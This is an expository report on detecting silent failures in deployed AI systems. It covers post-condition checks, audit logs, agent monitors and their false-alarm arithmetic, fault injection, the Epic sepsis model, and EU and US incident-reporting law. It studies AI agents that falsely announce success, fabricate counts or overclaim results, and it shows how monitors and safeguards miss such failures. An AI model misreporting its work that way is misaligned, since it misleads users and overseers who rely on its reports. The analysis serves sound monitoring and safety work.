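The most useful check on an agent is often a post-condition check, which tests whether its action had the intended effect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. A post-condition check would confirm that the database contains exactly one refund of that amount for that booking.

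The paper calls such a claim a *false success*. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, 75.8% of failures by agents that explicitly announce completion were false successes. If such an agent failed 20% of its tasks, about 15% of all its tasks would end in a false success.

Asking a second language model to judge the transcript is a poor way to detect silent failures, because these judges treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task was completed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif) cites a finding that no combination of judge and prompting strategy, out of five of each, exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on a customer-service benchmark. A simple classifier based on the vocabulary of the closing message reached 0.83.

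A good check uses evidence gathered independently of the agent's own report and tests for unwanted changes. In the Gemini CLI case, software could have recorded every file's name and contents, then confirmed that "project" was a folder before the agent moved anything into it.

Wu describes a failure that reading back the saved notes would have exposed. For about five months, two jobs sent notes to a knowledge base using command options that the receiving program did not recognize. The program discarded each note's text, stored the name of the first option in its place, printed "recorded" and returned success. It saved 327 notes this way, and they fed into weekly reviews and nightly summaries. The operator found them while investigating something else, after noticing a count of zero that should have been positive.

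Post-condition checks cover only the conditions someone has specified. Finding the refund in the database doesn't show that the customer was entitled to it, just as the tests in the study by Bai and colleagues didn't show that the code was secure.

### Outcomes and complaints

Outcomes and complaints can reveal failures that nobody thought to check for. A team can use them only if it can trace each one to a decision, so the system should store an identifier for every decision and the software versions involved. Engineers can then compare complaint rates between versions or servers. When complaints about Claude jumped in August 2025, comparing rates by server might have helped engineers find the misrouted requests sooner.

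Complaints miss failures that the affected people can't recognize. A patient who never gets a follow-up call has no reason to suspect that a model should have triggered one. Even if all 15 patients affected each day suspected it and one in 50 complained, the hospital would receive about two complaints a week.

Regularly reading the output can partly make up for this. In August 2026, Wu's operator noticed that a nightly summary contained an invented credibility label and too high a rating for a social-media source. The automated checks had missed both errors, and the operators wrote a rule for them the same day. Another summary listed 19 sources as analyzed in depth, although four had never reached the model. Wu now requires every reported count to have a test that compares it with what the software processed.

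### Can metrics stay flat while behavior gets worse?

Bajaj argues in *Evaluation Blindness* that standard metrics can look normal while a system is failing. In one example, taken from Pandey, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five weekly periods while output diversity fell by a factor of about 6.5. These figures come from a simulation, though Bajaj presents them as empirical data. Pandey generated 100 outputs per period, drew them from 20 categories at first and from 3 at the end, and set the accuracy within that range throughout. The example illustrates Bajaj's argument but can't show that this happens in practice.

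Pandey also describes problems in real systems. In one, a service that supplied user profiles began to time out, and the software substituted stored or default values in the correct format. The logs recorded no failures, while wrong approvals rose slightly for one group of requests. The team found the cause by comparing delays in the service with changes in the decisions. Pandey gives no figures for this case.

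There are other reasons to be cautious about Bajaj's paper. It discloses that Pandey was the second person to classify its incidents, and Pandey agreed with Bajaj on all 20 in the sample. Its reference list also has the wrong titles and authors for both Wu's June study and *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*.

The claim that metrics can stay flat during a failure is still correct. If accuracy falls from 90% to 40% for a group that makes up 2% of cases, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for chance. The Kimi K2 test is also better evidence than the simulation, because the broken chat template sharply reduced valid tool calls without changing the number of completed requests. These examples don't show how often metrics stay flat during a failure, but they do support breaking metrics down by group and recording whether each tool returned complete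 data, partial data or an error.

### What an agent's log must contain

After an agent does damage, engineers need to find out where a false belief entered its context and what followed from it. Running the agent again may not help, because the model may choose different commands and the files may have changed. The log must therefore hold enough to reconstruct the original run.

| What to record | What engineers can learn from it | Earlier example |
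|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model, system prompt, chat template, tools and agent software, with all settings | Whether something changed before the failure | The word limit added to Claude Code's prompt |
| The full input at each step, including any summary that replaced earlier text | Which facts and instructions the model received | Yue's lost instruction |
| Every command exactly as the software ran it | What the agent did | The "move" commands that overwrote Gupta's files |
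| Raw tool results, with error output, exit codes and times | Whether an empty result meant "nothing found" or "failed" | The blocked diagnostic tools in Wu's system |
| Every check, marked as passed, failed or not run | Whether a safeguard was working | The 67 checks that ran no code |
| All messages to and from the user, with times | What the user knew and had approved | The orders to stop that Yue sent |

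The software should save tool results before any other program shortens or rewrites them. In Wu's June study, the original error message identified the exhausted quota, but later software layers removed that detail.

The log needs to include both the model's final report and the raw results, because the two often differ and an investigator has to compare them to notice. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analyzed 800 runs by eight models on research tasks and found clear overclaiming in 78.1% of them. Models' written reasoning can also help, but it is becoming a less reliable guide to how they decide what to do.

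Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the log. Abolfadl's system uses a *hash chain*. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data change. Each log entry includes the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain at that point. The method can't prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. It also needs a separate record of how long the chain should be. Wu found that one program for verifying such logs reported no problem when the whole log had been deleted.

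### Privacy and storage

A complete log of an AI system copies the private data the system handles, such as a hospital's patient records or a user's inbox, and the data can leak from that copy too. Naagarajan and Streif note that monitoring real logs would require data-protection measures, including users' rights to see and delete their data. But restricting access can slow the investigation of failures, as privacy rules did when Anthropic was investigating its serving bugs.

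Some checks need very little stored data. The hospital can compare the two pipelines within its own network, keep the full values only for records that differ, and delete the rest. Replacing an admission count with its hash would offer little protection, because anyone could hash the numbers from 0 to 20 and see which one matches.

Deleting an entry would break a hash chain, so engineers can instead encrypt each person's text with a separate key, store the encrypted text outside the chain and put only its hash in the chain. Destroying a person's key then makes their text unreadable without affecting the chain.

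Logs of an agent's inputs grow quickly because each input repeats most of the previous one. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and its input grows steadily to 200,000 tokens. Saving every input in full takes about 5 million tokens, or 20 megabytes of text, while saving only what is new at each step takes less than 1 megabyte. For 10,000 runs a day, that is roughly 200 gigabytes compared with 8. ByteDance similarly logs only each user's most recent actions with the relevant timestamps and reconstructs the rest from stored history, although this adds a step that can go wrong.

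A team could also keep complete logs for a short time and a random sample for longer. The sample is enough to estimate how often the pipelines disagree, but it probably won't include the run a particular user asks about. The longest silent failure in Wu's June study lasted 60 days, so a team that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the record of how it began.

### Two recent monitors for agents

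A monitor can read an agent's log as the agent writes it and raise an alarm when a run looks abnormal. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested monitors that learn only from successful runs. These monitors use the text of each step, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details such as which tool the agent called. The whole study covers 2,823 runs.

In one set of 30 runs without planted faults, 11 failed. In seven the agent stopped without an answer, and in three it made up a count. The monitors caught none of the early stops and only one of the three made-up counts. A five-line program that checks whether the last step is empty or only a tool call caught all seven early stops, with no false alarms.

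Dubey then wrote two fixed checks for tasks in which the agent reports a total. One recalculates the total from the results that the tools returned, and the other confirms that the agent made every required call. Recalculation alone caught 60% of the failures, and the two checks together caught 96%, with no false alarms in 63 successful runs. The monitor caught 54% of the failures and raised false alarms in 11 of the 63 successful runs. On 120 later runs, with the checks unchanged, recalculation alone caught 54% of the failures and the two checks together caught 93%, with no false alarms in 64 successful runs. By the 3/n rule, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%.

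The checks also caught all 26 fabrications that Dubey deliberately provoked. Recalculating the answer therefore easily exposes fabricated results that are hard to detect with the statistical monitor. But many tasks have no total to recalculate and no fixed list of required calls. The checks also can't detect a plausible but wrong number from a tool. If a price service returns $412 for a $421 ticket, the agent's total matches the tool's result, and only an outside source can reveal the error.

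Like some image classifiers, the monitor depends heavily on the conditions it was trained in. When it was calibrated on one family of models and applied to another, its AUROC was 0.527 and it raised false alarms on 75% of successful runs. Recalibrating it on the new family raised its AUROC to 0.885. An operator who switches models therefore has to recalibrate the monitor.

Acting on the alarms raised overall success from 52% to 73%. When a check failed, Dubey returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts, told it which check had failed and let it continue. This rescued 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% for simply trying again.

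Naagarajan and Streif studied 660 customer-service runs, only 64 of which succeeded, to see how much of a monitor's apparent ability to detect failures comes from obvious patterns. Failed runs tend to be longer, so a rule that only counts steps reached an AUROC of 0.716, and one that measures transcript length reached 0.640. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity reached 0.787. This was clearly better than transcript length, but the advantage over counting steps is less certain because the margins of error overlap. On the airline tasks, the monitor and the step count scored almost the same, at 0.783 and 0.769.

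The internal monitor is also weaker on failures without any tool error, which are the main concern here. Its AUROC fell to 0.624 when the experimenters kept only those failures. Operators who rent a model from another company usually can't read its internal activity.

Simple rules do even better at a related task, identifying the step at which a run went wrong. On three sets of runs, always choosing the last step was right in 67% to 96% of cases, more often than any method tested there. This is largely because of how researchers label the data. If an agent gives up without doing irreversible harm, they conventionally label the step where it gave up as the point of failure, and that step is usually near the end. Only 66 of the 596 failures had a step that demonstrably put the goal out of reach, and on failures of that kind the last-step rule was barely better than chance.

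False alarms limit how operators can use even the best of these monitors. If the internal monitor's threshold is set to flag 10% of successful runs, 25% of its alerts are correct when 5% of runs fail, and only 6% are correct when 1% fail. In 10,000 runs with 100 failures, it would flag about 63 failures and 990 successful runs. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to choose which runs people review first. They also warn that an operator could use such a monitor to find failed runs and quietly discard them, so the alerts belong in the audit log.

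### Breaking the system on purpose

A monitor may raise no alarms because the system is healthy or because the monitor isn't working. Engineers can test the monitor by deliberately causing a failure, a practice called *fault injection*, and checking whether the alarm goes off.

Wu used a variant of this on a new monitor that checks the assistant's output for signs of fabrication, such as error codes presented as news. Fixed rules examine each text first. If one is triggered, a language model reviews the text and must quote its evidence word for word, and software discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the text. To test the rules, Wu took six known cases and switched off the rule that caught each one. Every case then went undetected, which shows that each detection depended on its rule.

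With all its rules on, the monitor caught all six known cases, which had guided the design of the rules, and raised no false alarms on four legitimate texts. It caught none of four new kinds of fabrication. The monitor could not have detected 16 of 24 past incidents, such as a failed backup, because they left no text for it to check. It raised no alarms in its first 12 recorded days of full operation. Wu had committed in advance to treating such a result as an absence of evidence, and so reported no precision figure.

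The monitor also had ten silent failures of its own during development. For about two months, its test suite added invented failures to the real record of the assistant's performance. The setting meant to let its findings affect quality scores was not connected to the program. After Wu fixed that, the reports stated that the findings affected the scores when they did not. The monitor would also have recorded a status of "ok" even if it had failed to save its daily report. People found all ten failures by auditing the code, tracing the data and reading the monitor's reports critically, not through its normal operation.

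Later audits found similar faults in the assistant's other safeguards. One alert was supposed to go off when no language model was available, but it searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. The alert's test passed because the test supplied the phrase. A scan for leaked passwords gave the same reassuring result whether it found nothing or failed to run. The auditors found these faults by asking what result each check would give if the thing it was checking had already failed.

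Fault injection tests only the part of the system between the planted fault and the point where engineers look for a response. In a second *Harbormaster* drill, a new model received a growing share of requests until a planted fault appeared at 25%, and the software correctly returned all requests to the old model. But the drill supplied the alarm directly, so it tested the response but not the formula that decides when to raise an alarm.

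The hospital should therefore introduce its test fault as early in the process as possible and follow it to the end. Without warning the staff on duty, it could stop the record system from linking a fictional patient to four admissions, then measure how long someone takes to start investigating.

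## Why do warnings fail to reach someone who can act?

A monitor can detect a failure without preventing any harm. Someone has to read the alarm, distinguish it from false alarms, and have enough information and authority to act on it.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases and 1 in 1,000 fails. A monitor catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the sound cases. It flags 90 of the 100 failures and 4,995 of the 99,900 sound cases. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged cases are failures, or about 1 in 57.

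In general, if π is the share of cases that fail, s the share of failures the monitor catches and f the share of sound cases it flags, the share of alarms that are correct is

PPV = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

When failures are rare, positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, depends mostly on the false-flag rate, f. Catching every failure would still make only 1 alarm in 51 correct, but cutting f from 5% to 0.5% would make 15% correct. PPV also depends on how common failures are in the test data. If developers test the original monitor on a collection in which 10% of cases are failures, two-thirds of its alarms will be correct, which greatly overstates its usefulness in service.

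An employee who dismissed all 5,085 alarms unread would be right 98% of the time. Reading them at five minutes each would take more than ten working weeks. If the staff have time for one alarm in ten, chosen at random, they will find about nine of the 100 failures, so a monitor that detects 90% of failures leads to action on about 9%. People who receive mostly false alarms tend to stop responding to them, which is called *alert fatigue*. The engineers at Meta who silenced their data alerts had a reasonable motive, because false alarms took time from other work, but silencing the alerts also meant that correct alarms could no longer reach them.

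Staff can find more failures in the same time by reading the most suspicious alarms first. Most monitors already compute the score needed to rank them, before applying a threshold. If the 500 highest-scoring alarms include 60 of the 90 detected failures, a team that reads only those alarms will miss 30 failures but still find many more than the roughly nine it would expect from 500 random alarms.

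Requiring a second signal also helps. Suppose a second monitor has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent. Both monitors will flag 81 of the failures and about 250 sound cases, so roughly 1 alarm in 4 is correct. However, 19 failures go unflagged instead of 10. Most of the benefit disappears if the monitors share many of their mistakes. If the second one also flags half of the sound cases that the first wrongly flagged, only 1 alarm in 32 is correct. Two models trained on similar data may well overlap this much. A nurse who examines the patient has different evidence, and so probably makes different mistakes.

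### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Hospitals commonly install such tools without first testing them on their own patients, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

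An earlier study, led by Wong and published in 2021, was an *external validation*, in which researchers outside the company tested the model on their own patients in Michigan. According to a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At those rates, for every 1,000 patients with sepsis, it would flag 330 and miss 670, along with flagging about 2,400 patients without sepsis. A missed patient has a low score, so nothing draws attention to the error.

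At a PPV of 12%, the software flags about eight patients for each one who has sepsis. Another review, *Transforming sepsis management*, reports about 109 alerts per true case, probably because it counts every alert rather than every patient. The software can recalculate a patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can cross the threshold many times, and staff experience the larger number.

The model's use of antibiotics as an input may have been part of the problem. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert triggered by the order comes too late to help much. The model's performance also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

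In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed some of the criticisms and could be adjusted to each hospital's past patients. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites. Wong and colleagues then tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four health systems.

| Measure, lowest to highest of the four systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
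| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at every site, and its AUROCs were broadly in line with Epic's own figures. But staff would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced their number but couldn't make the remaining alerts more accurate, so Wong and colleagues also suggest a second check, such as a nurse's bedside assessment. Other sepsis models also produce many false alerts. *Transforming sepsis management* reports that TREWS, a widely cited competitor, has a PPV of about 27%, so nearly three in four of its alerts are false.

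The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With Emory's threshold, the Michigan hospital would have had fewer false alarms but missed many more patients, and the drop in alerts might have looked like an improvement.

Even the 60% figure leaves some patients out. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of care if no blood count is available yet. The study therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients were 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. In Michigan, where the share was 30%, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases. The study also counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognized would not appear among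 the missed cases, so the true miss rate could be higher.

According to Epic, 95 health care organizations were using the second version at 731 hospitals by August 2025, and more than 100 organizations were still using the first. The study wasn't designed to measure whether either version saves lives.

### Who holds which evidence

Finding a failure like this one requires the model's score, the patient's outcome and enough cases to rule out chance, and usually nobody has all three.

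| | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training data and the company's own test results | Outcomes for the people the model affects |
| Deploying organization | Live inputs, alerts and some outcomes | Training data, the model's internals and other customers' failures |
| Affected person | Direct experience of the harm | The score, the log and often the knowledge that a model was involved |

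Suppose a model misses five more sepsis cases a month than it should at each of 100 hospitals. Each hospital could attribute its five to chance. The developer could recognize a pattern in all 500, but only if the hospitals compared scores with outcomes and sent it the results. The family of a patient who died may know that treatment came late, but they can't look up whether the score was low, or whether an alert went off or somebody had silenced it. Direct evidence may also arrive too late, as it did for Cruise's remote operators.

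The split is partly deliberate. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites work on the legal obstacles: logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent, and a developer may have promised its business customers not to share their data. Removing names doesn't fully solve this, because the times and details of an AI agent's actions can still identify its user.

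### What practitioners told NIST

That report, AI 800-4, comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST staff held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers.

NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the findings, includes two barriers that bear directly on silent failures: difficulty detecting "performance degradation and drift", and "fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure". Fragmented logging is a particular problem for agents because one request may pass through a company's app, a model on another company's servers and several outside tools, each with its own log. If the logs share no identifier, an investigator may be unable to match the model's command with the tool's error.

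The agency also found a lack of trusted guidelines and standards for monitoring. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure, and one said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly. An alarm is of little use unless someone has decided who will respond and whether that person may switch the system off. Participants were also unsure where to report a model's misbehavior, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Rao and colleagues add that public incident databases each use their own criteria. A participant noted that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which cannot include failures that nobody has noticed.

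This is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't show how common silent failures are or which monitoring methods work. The participants were already interested in monitoring. The staff began with 23 papers and added others by following citations and participants' suggestions, so the papers were not a random sample either. Relatively little of the material dealt with monitoring infrastructure, which includes logging.

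### Would the law reveal an unnoticed failure?

Several laws require companies to keep logs, monitor their systems or report incidents. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Duty | Applies from | What triggers it | Could it reveal a failure nobody has noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: automatic logs | December 2027 or August 2028 | Use of the system | Only if somebody examines the logs |
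| EU: monitoring by the deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 | Use of the system | Yes, if the instructions call for suitable checks |
| EU: monitoring by the provider | August 2026, with little effect so far | Sale or first use | Yes, if the data include outcomes |
| EU: serious-incident reports | August 2026, with little effect so far | Awareness of an incident | Only at other sites, after someone notices it at one |
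| US: automated-driving crash reports | 2021 | Notice of a crash | Sometimes, if the crash itself is obvious |
| US: medical-device reports | Already in force | Awareness of a possible injury or dangerous malfunction | Only at other sites |

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing whether people qualify for credit, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The *provider* is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer* is the organization that uses it.

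The logging duty was due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, along with the other requirements for high-risk systems and the deployers' duties, to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private hospital could therefore use a model released in 2027 for years without any of these duties applying, provided the model is unchanged.

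The rules on providers' monitoring and incident reports are in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as the date the incident-reporting rules start to apply. But both duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the duties probably have little practical force before then.

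Once the logging duty applies, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* specifies what logs must contain at minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Other systems must record events "relevant for" identifying risks and monitoring the system, which leaves open whether to keep the raw inputs and tool results an investigator would need.

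*Article 26* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is long enough for the 60-day backup failure in Wu's system, but it could be too short for a lender who needs a year to learn whether a loan was sound. Keeping logs also doesn't guarantee that anyone can use them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that mid-sized companies usually have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

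Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. The hospital whose record system returned 0 for unmatched patients would find the fault if those instructions required it to compare live admission counts with recomputed ones. If they required only a check that the service was running, the hospital could comply fully and never find the fault.

The provider's duty to monitor its system is the one most likely to reveal an unnoticed failure. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so they can't simply wait for complaints. However, the data "may be provided by deployers", and the article doesn't require anyone to check a random sample of decisions against the right answers. A provider that analyzed only response times and user ratings would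 still miss the same failures. Much will depend on the Commission's guidance for monitoring plans, due by September 2, 2027. The 2026 amendment made the Commission's template voluntary to give companies more flexibility.

Incident reports depend on somebody noticing the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of the provider or the deployer becoming aware of it. If neither does, the deadline never starts. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, and injuries fall under the separate rules on devices.

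Reports can still expose hidden failures elsewhere. If one hospital discovers that a model misreads images from a new scanner, its report could lead other hospitals with that scanner to check for the same problem. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this purpose as an "early warning system". The guidance was due in August 2025, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft in August 2026. The guidance will need to settle which incidents count as serious, since *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies applying that threshold uniformly as a key difficulty.

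Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents. This duty has the same weakness, because developers can report only incidents they have found.

In the United States, a standing order from the vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A crash report can reveal a failure that the car's software did not register, because a damaged car or an injured person is hard to overlook. But the order does not cover a driverless car that enters a closed lane and hits nothing. Reporting also depends on the company having "notice" of the crash, a term that a 2023 amendment clarified (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). Crashes missing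 from a company's records can also be missing from the regulator's, as Tesla's possible under-reporting illustrates.

Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* reports that an amendment in force since June 2025 significantly eased some of the order's reporting duties but kept its basic structure. Future rules may cover more than crashes. A planned rulemaking listed by the Office of Management and Budget would seek public comment on repeatable tests of driving behavior and on measures to predict and track safety. Repeatable tests could expose a weakness before anyone is hurt, but only in situations the regulator thinks to include.

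US rules on medical devices also depend mainly on someone noticing a problem. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way likely to cause one if it happened again. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA encouraged makers of AI devices to plan how they would monitor performance in use, which could reveal unnoticed failures, but the guidance is not binding. Some software that supports doctors' decisions doesn't legally count as a device. When a risk score wrongly stays low, the patient's decline can look like the natural course of the illness, so the hospital and the manufacturer may both be unaware that there is anything to report.
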